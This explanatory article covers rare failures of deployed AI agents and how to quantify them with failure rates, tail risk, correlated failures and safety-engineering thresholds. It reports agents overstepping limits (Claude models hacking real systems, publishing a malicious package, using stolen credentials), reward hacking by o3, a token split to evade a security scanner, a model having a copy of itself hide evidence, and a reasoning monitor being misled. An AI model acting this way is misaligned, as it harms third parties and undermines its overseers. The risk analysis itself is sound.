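# Rare failures of deployed AI agents and why they matter in security

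## What counts as a rare failure of an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as commands, files, accounts and messages, over several steps and with little or no human approval. Companies use agents to write and release software, manage databases and serve customers. A person has to act on a chatbot's wrong answer before it does much harm, but an agent acts on its own output, so it may have issued a refund or deleted a file before anyone checks.

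Some failures of AI agents occur only once in a thousand or once in a million attempts, but a company whose agents make millions of attempts should still expect them. Whether a given failure rate is acceptable also depends on how much harm each failure does and whether someone checks the agent's work before it takes effect. A coding assistant that proposes a broken change once in a thousand attempts wastes a few minutes of a programmer's time, provided that the programmer reads the change before it takes effect. An agent that wipes a live database once in a thousand attempts, with nobody checking, is not fit for use. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues similarly that an agent which completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

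### Runs, steps and varying outcomes

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from instruction to finish. At each step of a run, the model reads the instruction and the record of what has happened since, then produces text requesting an action, such as a click, a command or a database query. The software around the model carries out the action and returns the result. A run may take a few steps or last many hours. The failure rate per run is the share of runs in which a defined kind of misbehaviour occurs.

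Two runs of an agent can end differently even when they begin with the same instruction. A language model usually chooses each word or part of a word at random from the likely continuations, and a different choice early on changes the input to every later step. The environment can also vary between runs, as when a web page loads slowly or a colleague has moved a file. Many instructions can be interpreted in more than one way, so an agent may choose a different plan each time.

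*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) tested these causes on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. The researchers then changed one factor at a time. Switching off random sampling in three smaller models made two more consistent and one less so, and none became fully reliable. Cosmetic changes to the environment cut the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three runs from 61% to 56%. Spelling out in the instructions what counted as success raised that share for GPT-5 from 45% to 58%.

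Random sampling only partly explains why an agent's results vary between runs of the same task. Rabanser and colleagues set sampling randomness to zero wherever the model's provider allowed it, ran each task five times, and still found low consistency in all 15 models they tested. They name tiny rounding differences in the arithmetic as one of the remaining causes. These differences can depend on how many other requests the provider's servers are handling. The amount of variation also differs between models. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that the share of tasks with varying results ranged from 18% to 46% across models on the same 50 tasks.

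These experiments measured whether agents finished their tasks, but harmful conduct also varies from run to run. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company's Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. The models were attempting capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must break into a machine and retrieve a secret piece of data. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left the test machines online. In one case, an internal research model worked out partway through its attack that the target was real, and stopped. When Anthropic later reran that model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most reruns, and the company concluded that the model may have stopped the first time by luck.

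### Mistakes, outsiders and scheming

Suppose an agent deletes a table of customer records. It may have made an honest mistake, misreading a table's name when a manager asked it to clear out old test data. An outsider may have provoked the deletion by putting an instruction to delete the table in a support ticket. Or the agent may have been scheming, deleting the table because it held evidence that the agent had faked earlier work, then reporting a routine clean-up.

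The outsider's technique is prompt injection, which means placing text where an agent will read it in order to make the agent follow the outsider's instructions. A model is scheming when it covertly pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) gives three conditions for scheming: the model has goals other than the intended ones, pursues them consistently across many situations, and has enough information about its own situation to act on it. Because nobody can observe a model's goals directly, researchers count covert actions instead. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines these as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information.

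It is not clear that any deployed model schemes in the full sense. In 2025 Apollo Research found covert behaviour in several leading models but no sign of models pursuing longer-term goals of their own accord. There are now partial cases. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, noted that OpenAI had reported incidents in which its model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misalignment.

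Much misbehaviour falls between an honest mistake and scheming. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program but wrote one that found and returned the answer the scoring system had already computed. Asked ten times whether this plan respected the user's intention, the model answered "no" every time. So it had not misunderstood the task, but it was not acting covertly either, since it had described the trick openly in its code. In another task, the same model often wrote code to read the answers to a contest when there were none to read. METR counted this as cheating but admitted that the label was doubtful.

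When an agent deletes a customer table, the log records a command, an account and a time. Those entries may be the same whether the agent made a mistake, followed an injected instruction or was scheming. If the log also keeps everything the agent read, it will include the hostile support ticket that carried the injection. Telling a mistake from a scheme is harder, because the evidence is the model's own account of what it was doing.

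A model's written reasoning can mislead people who investigate its failures. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository of Python software, while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that the internet around it was simulated. In July Anthropic took that reasoning largely at face value and judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment. It later withdrew that judgement, after its researchers edited the evidence in the transcript and reran the model from those points. Clearer signs of a real internet made little difference to what the model did, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the conduct to biased reasoning and recklessness. It still found no goal beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide evidence, so this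 was not scheming. When Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning after the fact, the monitor also missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the claim that the internet was simulated.

Security teams have to plan for all three sources of failure because they may never learn which one they faced and because the remedies differ. Clearer instructions reduce honest mistakes but do little against an outsider who rewrites the hostile text until it works, or against a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Removing the agent's permission to delete the table helps in all three cases.

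### Severity, blast radius and tail risk

Severity is how much harm a failure does when it happens, as distinct from how often it happens. Rabanser and colleagues keep the two apart by scoring severity only over tasks in which the agent broke a rule, with weights of 0.25 for a low-severity violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one. Risk is then the product:

risk = probability of a violation × average severity of the violations

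An agent that breaks a rule in 2% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, has a risk of 0.01 on this scale. An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of tasks, always with the highest severity, has the same risk.

Others grade severity by conduct. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, scores each case on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and what it did to avoid detection. An accidental deletion would not register on that scale, however much damage it did. Graders must also choose whether to score what happened or what could have happened. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) lists among its low-severity incidents an agent that issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on a machine. The command timed out before it executed, but a stricter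 grader might have scored the attempt rather than the outcome.

How bad a failure can get depends largely on its blast radius, which is everything a single failure can damage given the agent's permissions and connections. A deletion command that would be harmless in a disposable copy of a database can destroy a company's working data if the agent has live credentials, as happened at PocketOS. The blast radius depends on the access the agent actually has, which may be wider than the access its operators think they have granted. Anthropic's exercises were supposed to affect only fictional machines, but Anthropic reported that the package Mythos 5 published stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

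Training and testing remove many failures before release. The misbehaviour that remains is residual failure. For example, when OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 not to act covertly, its rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to a residual 0.4%.

Tail risk is the part of the total risk that comes from rare events with very large losses. An agent that fails in one run out of 100 and loses $10 each time has the same average loss, ten cents per run, as an agent that fails in one run out of a million and loses $100,000 each time. Over 10,000 runs, the first agent will almost certainly lose about $1,000, which a business can budget for. The second has a 99% chance of losing nothing and a 1% chance of losing at least $100,000, so a year without a failure is weak evidence that it is safe. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging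 it with the other measures would give a respectable score to an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic 1% of the time.

### The denominator of a failure rate

A failure rate is meaningless unless we know its denominator. Suppose 100 users start a total of 1,000 runs of 50 steps each, and the agent takes one forbidden action in each of two runs, for two different users. A vendor could truthfully advertise a failure rate of one in 25,000 per step, one in 500 per run or one in 50 per user.

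Counting by step can also miss a failure. OpenAI describes a run in which a security scanner blocked an agent after detecting an authentication token in its code. The agent then split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them when the program ran. Each step could pass inspection on its own, even though no one would have approved the result.

Even when failures are counted per run, the rate depends heavily on the choice of tasks. METR found that an early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad suite of software tasks, though METR may have missed some instances. On one task in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, the same model eventually cheated in every run. METR's suggested explanations include the difficulty of the RE-Bench tasks and the model's ability to see the entire scoring function there, which made it easier to exploit. METR also believes that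 the prompts and the exact phrasing of a task influence the cheating rates it observes.

Many published rates come from scenarios built to provoke failure. Apollo Research put models in situations where covert action would serve a goal, though it never instructed them to act covertly. The 13% rate for o3 applies to those situations and is not an estimate for ordinary office work. Catalogues of incidents show that failures happen, but they have no denominator from which to calculate a rate. This is true of METR's collection of 44 cases, most of which come from real use or from tests not designed to elicit them.

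Anthropic's incidents give very different rates for closely related behaviour. In its first review, Anthropic found six offending runs among 141,006 in which a model could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. It later found a seventh in a set of transcripts the review had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no further cases as serious. Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million. But when Anthropic recreated the circumstances of the Mythos 5 incident as a test, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. Most of the 481 million transcripts involved nothing like those circumstances, so the one-in-69-million rate mainly reflects how rarely they arose. A company deploying an agent would need to know how often its own work will create such circumstances.

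## From a failure rate per run to incidents and losses

Once a company has a failure rate that fits its own work, it can estimate how many incidents to expect. If an agent fails with probability p in each run and makes n runs, then:

expected failures = n × p

An agent that fails once in 1,000 runs and makes 5,000 runs a week will fail about five times a week on average. To find the chance of at least one failure, suppose for now that every run has the same failure rate and that no run affects another. One run goes well with probability 1 − p, and n runs all go well with probability (1 − p)^n, so:

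chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If an agent fails in one of every 1,000 runs on average, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% after 100 runs, 63% after 1,000 and over 99% after 5,000. A one-in-a-million failure also has a 63% chance of appearing within a million runs, because when the failure rate is small, the chance depends almost entirely on the failure rate multiplied by the number of runs. A developer that cuts its agent's failure rate to a tenth while its customers make ten times as many runs should therefore expect as many incidents as before. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that if more than a billion people run agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure can happen many times.

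### How a rate per step compounds

The same formula turns a failure rate per step into a rate per run. If each step fails with probability q and a run has s steps, the run fails with probability 1 − (1 − q)^s. If q is one in 100,000 and a run has 200 steps, the failure rate is about 0.2%, or one run in 500. A company that does 1,000 such runs a day should expect about two failures a day. If its runs grow to 2,000 steps, the rate rises to about one run in 50.

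This calculation assumes a constant hazard, meaning that the chance of failing at the next step, given that the run has survived so far, is always the same. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by Toby Ord, argued that a constant hazard could explain how METR's measured success rates fall as tasks get longer. Each agent would then have a half-life, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Under this model, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as its half-life. An agent with a half-life of ten hours would reach 99.9% only on tasks that take a person at most about 52 seconds.

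Ord has since concluded that the hazard probably falls as a task goes on. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curves behind this conclusion cannot establish it, because differences between tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose half of an agent's tasks carry a 1% hazard at every step and the other half carry a 0.01% hazard. The average hazard starts at about 0.5%. After 500 steps, nearly all runs of the riskier tasks have failed, so the average among the remaining runs is about 0.02%, even though no task has become safer.

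Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish between these explanations. When Zhao analyzed repeated runs in an earlier release of METR's data, the results for five leading models were evidence against a constant or falling hazard. In a newer release, the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human working times. The conclusion also rests on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, and all of these figures concern failure to finish a task, not harmful conduct. For now, a company that has tested only short runs has little basis for predicting the failure rate of long ones.

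Steps also influence each other. An agent that retrieves a misleading document early in a run may build its plan on it and act on that plan much later. In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that safety checks miss such risks when they judge each step separately.

### A few prompts can carry most of the risk

Some prompts are far more dangerous than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a given behaviour when the model answers it once. One way to estimate it is to sample many answers to the same prompt and count how many show the behaviour. If a company sends n prompts once each, with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is:

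1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Jones and colleagues found that many prompts had small but non-zero probabilities, including some that the model refused on most attempts. Much of the risk often came from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, so they try to forecast how high those probabilities will be in a bigger deployment.

Suppose an agent handles 100,000 requests a day. Ten of them contain an unusual date format that makes it fail half the time, and each of the others has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure. The agent will fail 5.1 times a day on average, and the ten requests with the unusual date format will cause 98% of those failures. Yet a test of 1,000 requests chosen at random has about a 90% chance of including none with that format, in which case the agent would almost certainly complete the test without failing.

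The expected number of failures in a day is the sum of the individual probabilities, whether or not the requests are equally risky. But unequal risks can change the chance of at least one failure. If 1,000 independent requests each have a one-in-1,000 chance of failing, the expected number of failures is one, and the chance of at least one is 63%. If one request is certain to fail and the other 999 are safe, the expected number is still one, but a failure is certain.

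Evidence suggests that agents' results cluster by task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined repeated runs by 26 models on METR's 228 software tasks. If runs were independent and success depended only on the model and the task's length, all of a model's runs on a task should have ended the same way in about 60% of model-task pairs. They did so in 83%. An agent that has failed a task once is therefore more likely to fail it again than its average failure rate suggests, and retrying will help less than the formula for independent runs predicts.

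A company can do more about failures that cluster like this if it can identify the risky tasks. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks can have the same accuracy score as one that fails at random. If the company in the example discovers that the failures involve the date format, it can send those ten requests to a person. If the same 5.1 failures were scattered at random, it would have to check every request or accept the failures.

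### Failures that arrive together

So far we have assumed that runs fail independently. But copies of one model can fail together when they all meet the same trigger, such as a faulty software update or a badly worded policy document. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a single hostile prompt or unusual case can make every agent built on the same model fail at once. A company that uses one copy to check another may then mistake a shared error for confirmation.

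Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs a day and fails once in 1,000 runs on average. If its failures are independent, it has at least one on 63% of days, and the chance of more than ten in a day is about one in 100 million. Suppose instead that it never fails on 99 days out of 100, but on the remaining day a shared trigger gives every run a 10% chance of failure. The average is still one failure a day, but a day with the trigger has about 100. A company that tried this agent for a month would have a 74% chance of seeing no failures.

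*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves a general version of this result for repeated trials that share a hidden condition. It implies that, for the same average failure rate, a shared condition makes it less likely that at least one run fails and more likely that every run fails.

Even a weak correlation matters when there are many runs. Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of any two runs on the same day. The variance of the daily number of failures is then:

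n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

With 1,000 runs and a correlation of only 0.01, the variance is about 11 times what it would be if the runs were independent. To find the chance of a day without failures, we also need to know how the failure rate varies between days. A common choice is the beta distribution, which describes a quantity between 0 and 1 using two parameters, α and β. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), a paper on drawing many answers from one model, gives the formulas:

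α = p × (1 − ρ) / ρ and β = (1 − p) × (1 − ρ) / ρ

chance of no event in n attempts = B(α, β + n) / B(α, β)

Here B is the beta function, which most statistical software can calculate. For the agent with 1,000 runs a day, a failure rate of one in 1,000 and a correlation of 0.01, the chance of at least one failure in a day is about 21%, compared with 63% if the runs were independent. Days with at least one failure have 4.7 failures on average, up from 1.6 with independent runs.

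Using different models helps less than it would if their failures were independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus asked coding agents to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They collected versions from 23 models in three programming languages, then ran the 48 programs that passed an initial check on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, whereas independent failures would have produced about 115 such cases. Many of the shared failures came from parts of the specification that were difficult or ambiguous. A 1986 experiment found similar correlations among programs written by people.

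Redundancy still helped. Single programs failed on 387 inputs on average, while groups of three that decided by majority vote failed on 131. However, if the failures had been independent, a group of three would have failed on fewer than one input in the million.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports a similar problem in simulated financial markets. Two highly capable models from different companies had more correlated errors than two weaker models from the same company. It is unclear whether this holds outside those simulations. If it does, a company that buys its main agent and its backup from different suppliers will get less protection than it expects, especially if both models are among the best available.

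### A comparison with invented figures

These two workflows are invented. In one, an agent answers 50,000 customer-support tickets a day and fails on one in 1,000, losing $20 each time. In the other, an agent releases software 400 times a day and fails once in 10,000 runs. Engineers can reverse 98% of its failures at negligible cost, but the remaining 2%, which we can call disasters, are irreversible and cost $2 million each.

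| Per year | Support agent | Deployment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 18,250,000 | 146,000 |
| Expected failures | 18,250 | 14.6 |
| Expected disasters | none | 0.29 |
| Expected loss | $365,000 | $584,000 |
| Chance of at least one disaster | none | 25% |

The support agent fails 1,250 times as often as the deployment agent but has a lower expected loss. If its failures are independent, its annual loss will almost always fall within about $8,000 of $365,000, so the company can treat it as a running cost.

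The deployment agent loses nothing in three years out of four and at least $2 million in the other, so its average loss of $584,000 a year doesn't describe any actual year. Pan and colleagues likewise object to judging agents by their average safety cost, because a very large loss multiplied by a very small probability can still give a small number.

The support agent's losses are predictable only if its failures are independent. Suppose instead that a faulty policy document makes it mishandle every ticket on one day in 1,000, and that it never fails on other days. Its failure rate is still one in 1,000 and its expected loss still $365,000 a year, but each bad day costs $1 million, and there is a 31% chance of at least one in a year. A company that knew only the average rate could not tell whether its agent's failures were independent or clustered like this.

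### Expected shortfall

We can describe the tail by how much a company loses in its worst years. Banks have long used value at risk, a threshold that losses exceed only with a small chosen probability, such as 5%. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) called it the most popular measure of downside risk, but noted the criticism that it doesn't account for how severe the losses beyond the threshold are.

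If the deployment agent made only 50 runs a day, it would have a 3.6% chance of at least one disaster in a year. Since that is below 5%, the value at risk at the 5% level would be zero, whether a disaster cost $2 million or $200 million.

Expected shortfall avoids this problem by averaging the losses in the worst A% of cases, where the user chooses A (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001, *Expected Shortfall*). For the agent making 50 runs a day, the expected shortfall at 5% would be $1.46 million if a disaster cost $2 million, and $146 million if it cost $200 million.

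For the original deployment agent, with its 400 runs a day, we first need the chance of each number of disasters in a year:

| Disasters in a year | Chance | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.7% | $0 |
| 1 | 21.8% | $2 million |
| 2 | 3.2% | $4 million |
| 3 or more | 0.3% | $6 million or more |

The worst 5% of years include all those with two or more disasters, about 3.5% of years, and the other 1.5% are years with exactly one. These worst years average 1.78 disasters, so the expected shortfall is about $3.55 million, or six times the expected loss. For the support agent with independent failures, the same calculation gives about $371,000, less than 2% above its average loss.

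Losses from disasters come in jumps of $2 million, which makes expected shortfall easy to miscalculate. The value at risk for the deployment agent is $2 million, but averaging all years with a loss of at least that much gives too low a figure, $2.3 million, because it covers 25% of years instead of the worst 5%. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) points out that most definitions of the measure agree when losses vary smoothly but can differ when they come in jumps. The paper's own definition includes just enough of the years with a loss equal to the value at risk to make up the 5%.

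Pan and colleagues apply a related measure while an agent is working. Before each step, their system samples possible outcomes and averages the harm from the worst ones, giving the most harmful the most weight. It then compares the result with a safety budget for the whole run, so a risky early step reduces the risk allowed later. The system still depends on its estimates of harm, and a small sample may contain none of the rare outcomes that matter most.

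### When one loss would ruin the company

A company can rely on averages only if it survives long enough for good and bad years to balance out. Suppose the deployment agent saves a small firm $1 million a year, which the firm pays out to its owners. Subtracting the expected annual loss of $584,000 leaves an apparent gain of $416,000 a year. But if the firm has only $1.5 million in reserves and cannot borrow, a single disaster will close it. The firm has a 25% chance of closing in the first year and a 77% chance of closing within five.

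A large company with 100 such workflows should expect about 29 disasters a year, costing $58 million, and can budget for them if they are independent. But if all 100 workflows use the same model and encounter the same trigger, the company could lose $200 million in a day. Acerbi and Tasche prove that the expected shortfall of a combined portfolio is never more than the sum of its parts' expected shortfalls. The difference depends on whether the large losses tend to happen together.

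The small firm should therefore limit its chance of ruin as well as its expected loss. To keep the chance of a disaster to 1% each year, it needs to make disasters about 29 times rarer. It could do this by reducing the agent's failure rate from one in 10,000 to about one in 290,000, or by reducing the share of failures that are irreversible from 2% to 0.07%. That share depends on the firm's backups and the agent's permissions as well as on the model, so the firm can lower it without waiting for a better model.

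## What failure rates security and safety engineering accept

The small firm's limit of a 1% chance of disaster a year is a tolerable rate, meaning the highest frequency of a given harm that an organisation, standard or regulator allows. Industries whose failures can kill people have set such rates for decades. They usually sort possible failures into classes by severity and set lower frequency limits for the more severe classes.

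Civil aviation has one of the clearest schemes. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration on showing that an airliner's systems are safe, uses these classes:

| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
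| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The last figure comes from an overall aim of less than one accident in 10 million hours, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. If a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, each may account for only a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion hours. A company has to divide its limit in the same way. If the small firm had ten workflows that could each ruin it, a total limit of 1% a year would leave about 0.1% for each.

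Besides meeting the numerical limit on failure rates, the FAA expects manufacturers to show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. It generally considers a calculation insufficient on its own because the inputs are uncertain. An agent that could destroy a live database and all its backups with one mistaken command would break the single-failure rule even if it made that mistake once in a billion runs.

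### As low as reasonably practicable

Many industries set two limits on risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of British nuclear power, where a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which typically means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

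Suppose a company's agent already meets its upper limit for risk. If a $5,000 change to the agent's permissions would prevent $300,000 of expected losses, ALARP still requires the company to make the change. It would not require a $3 million system that prevents $10,000 of losses. Many cases are less clear because "grossly disproportionate" has no fixed numerical threshold. Koessler and colleagues note that critics find the principle vague and blame it for excessive caution and for stifling innovation. The principle does at least stop a company from treating the limit as a target and ignoring cheap improvements.

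### One in a thousand on the IEC 61508 scale

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as emergency shutdowns and railway signals. It applies to safety functions, which are actions that prevent a particular accident or reduce its harm. For example, a safety function might open a valve when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. The standard grades these functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4. PR electronics, a supplier of industrial electronics, lists the failure rates for each level:

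| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour in frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

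The International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes the standard, defines tolerable risk based on the current values of society (IEC, 2022). The standard does not set a limit on tolerable risk, so users decide how much they can tolerate and then work out which of the standard's levels they need.

A failure rate of one in 1,000 lies on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3, which may sound good enough for an AI agent. But that column describes a protective function, which has to act only when something else has already gone wrong. In the IEC's example, a hazard would kill someone about once in ten years without protection. A safety function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 makes this about once in 800 years. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* describes how engineers find the level they need from two rates, which are related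 as follows:

hazard rate = demand rate × probability of failure on demand

The demand rate is how often the protective function has to act, and the hazard rate is how often the accident still happens.

A failure rate that is tolerable in a safety check can be intolerable in an agent, because the agent is usually the source of the hazard and every run gives it another chance to cause harm. If the deployment agent from the previous section, which makes 146,000 runs a year, issued a destructive command in one run out of 1,000, it would do so 146 times a year. If a separate check blocked all but one in 1,000 of those commands, and its misses were independent of the agent's mistakes, a destructive command would get through about once in seven years.

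The right-hand column of the table is a better comparison for an agent that works all day. Omron explains that when a function operates continuously, its rate of dangerous failures is the hazard rate. An agent that makes one run an hour and fails dangerously in one run out of 1,000 has a failure rate at least 100 times what SIL 1 allows. The FAA would accept that hourly rate only for minor effects. In the invented example, the deployment agent caused 0.29 disasters a year, or one every 30,000 hours, which also fails to meet SIL 1. The small firm's limit of 1% a year is about one every 876,000 hours, which is within SIL 1.

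Under IEC 61508, a company also cannot claim that the ordinary control system of hazardous equipment fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, unless engineers built that system to the standard. This prevents the company from using an optimistic figure to justify a weaker safeguard. The same rule would make sense for agents, since a vendor's low failure rate makes it tempting to leave out a check.

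These scales were made mainly for injuries and deaths. A company has no reason to apply an aviation limit to $20 refund errors, but it needs to know which of its agent's other failures are equally minor.

### Annual losses and error budgets

Information security has traditionally measured risk in money. The annualised loss expectancy of a threat is the loss from one incident multiplied by the expected number of incidents per year, the same calculation that gave $584,000 for the deployment agent. It sets no maximum acceptable risk. Security teams use it to decide whether a safeguard is worth its price, so a measure that halved the number of disasters would be worth up to $292,000 a year. A company following this rule stops adding safeguards when the next one would cost more than it saves, whereas ALARP would require it to continue until the cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction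 in risk. Because annualised loss expectancy is an average, it also doesn't show the small firm's risk of ruin.

By contrast, a failure rate of one in 1,000 is ordinary in site reliability engineering, the practice Google developed for running large online services. Engineers choose a target, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding, and treat the remaining 0.1% as an error budget. With that target, a service that receives a million requests in a month can fail 1,000 of them. While some budget remains, engineers can release new features quickly. Once they have used it up, they slow down or stop releases until the service is reliable again.

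Error budgets work because a failed web request usually does little harm and the user can try again, and because failures are frequent enough for engineers to notice a problem while most of the budget is left. Neither is true of an irreversible error. With a target of 99.9%, the deployment agent could fail 12 times in its 12,000 runs a month. We would expect only 1.2 failures, so the agent would almost always stay within its budget, even in a month when one failure cost $2 million. That failure counts the same as a faulty release that an engineer reversed in a minute, and pausing releases afterwards does not bring the data back. A company can use an error budget for its agent's reversible failures, but it needs a separate and much lower limit for irreversible ones.

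### Whether numerical targets make sense for software

Engineers can estimate how often a mechanical part fails by observing many copies as they wear out, but software does not wear out. A faulty program and every copy of it fail whenever they meet the conditions that expose the fault. The IEC classes software errors as systematic failures, along with human error and incorrect specifications. Its overview cites a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems, in which more than 60% of the failures were present before the systems entered service. The study traced 44% of the incidents mainly to the specification, so a program can do exactly what its specification requires and still cause an accident.

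*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Ricky Butler and George Finelli, 1993) argues that no practical amount of testing could confirm failure rates as low as aviation requires. Testing one system for a billion hours would take about 114,000 years. Running several different programs together does not solve the problem, because showing that they fail independently would also take an impractical amount of testing. Engineers cannot just assume independence, since separately written programs often failed on the same inputs in the radar experiment described in the previous section.

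Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that if a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing and we know nothing else about it, it has only about an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing. They doubted that other kinds of evidence, such as the quality of the development process, could make up for the limits of testing.

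A target can improve a design even if nobody can measure whether the design meets it. Because engineers may be unable to test a complex system exhaustively, the FAA lets manufacturers rely instead on development assurance, which means writing down all the requirements, checking that they are complete and verifying that the design meets them. The process must be more rigorous when the possible harm is worse. A limit of one in a billion therefore leads a manufacturer to add independent backups and to examine the most dangerous functions most closely. This is a good reason to have targets, but it does not answer Butler and Finelli's objection to presenting such a figure as something engineers had established.

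The reply is weaker for AI agents, because nobody can trace the billions of learned numbers inside a language model back to written requirements, as engineers can with lines of flight-control software. Engineers can still do this for the conventional software around the model, such as the code that decides whether a deletion needs a person's approval. A target of one disaster in 100 years is therefore most useful as a requirement for that software. Ordinary testing can check much higher rates, such as one in 1,000, so the objections of 1993 apply less to them.

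### The comparison with human staff

A common objection to strict limits is that human staff also make mistakes, and some steal. No employer expects a clerk to make only one error in a billion, so it may seem unfair to demand this of an agent. Refusing to use agents can also leave customers worse off. Suppose human staff would mishandle one in 300 of the 18.25 million support tickets in the earlier example, and the agent one in 1,000. A company that refused the agent would make about 42,600 more mistakes a year, and its customers would probably wait longer for answers.

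This is a good argument for using the support agent if its mistakes are minor, reversible and independent. It is harder to apply to serious failures, partly because we rarely know how often people cause them. The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to put numbers on the probability of errors by flight or maintenance crews. Manufacturers instead have to verify that crews will recognise a warning and can reasonably be expected to respond in time.

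Employers limit how much each employee can spend, require a second signature for large payments and audit the accounts, rather than simply trusting that few employees will steal. A fair comparison between employees and agents therefore includes the controls each works under. A company that gives an agent an administrator's password and lets it act without approval trusts the agent more than it trusts most of its employees.

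Agents also work faster than people. An employee who deletes the wrong customer records by hand may get through a few dozen before a colleague notices, but an agent can delete them all in seconds. A person can delete as many just as quickly by running a faulty script, but careful companies already require someone to review scripts like that before they are run. An agent may write and run new scripts all day without review.

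The number of identical copies matters too. A badly worded policy that misleads every copy of an agent may confuse only some clerks, while others interpret it correctly or ask a supervisor. A bad training course can also mislead a whole department, but a human workforce usually varies more.

Employees who steal risk losing their jobs and going to prison. That risk deters some of them, and the victim can pursue those who steal anyway. An agent has no wages or liberty to lose, so any deterrent has to act on the company that deploys it or the developer that trained it. If the law makes those companies pay for the damage, they have a reason to limit what their agents can do, but if customers bear the losses, the companies may accept a failure rate that the customers would not.

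A company can reasonably use its staff's error rate as a benchmark for an AI agent that answers routine tickets. That rate is a poor guide for actions that could destroy the business, because the company would not let one employee take such an action alone.

### Thresholds for AI developers

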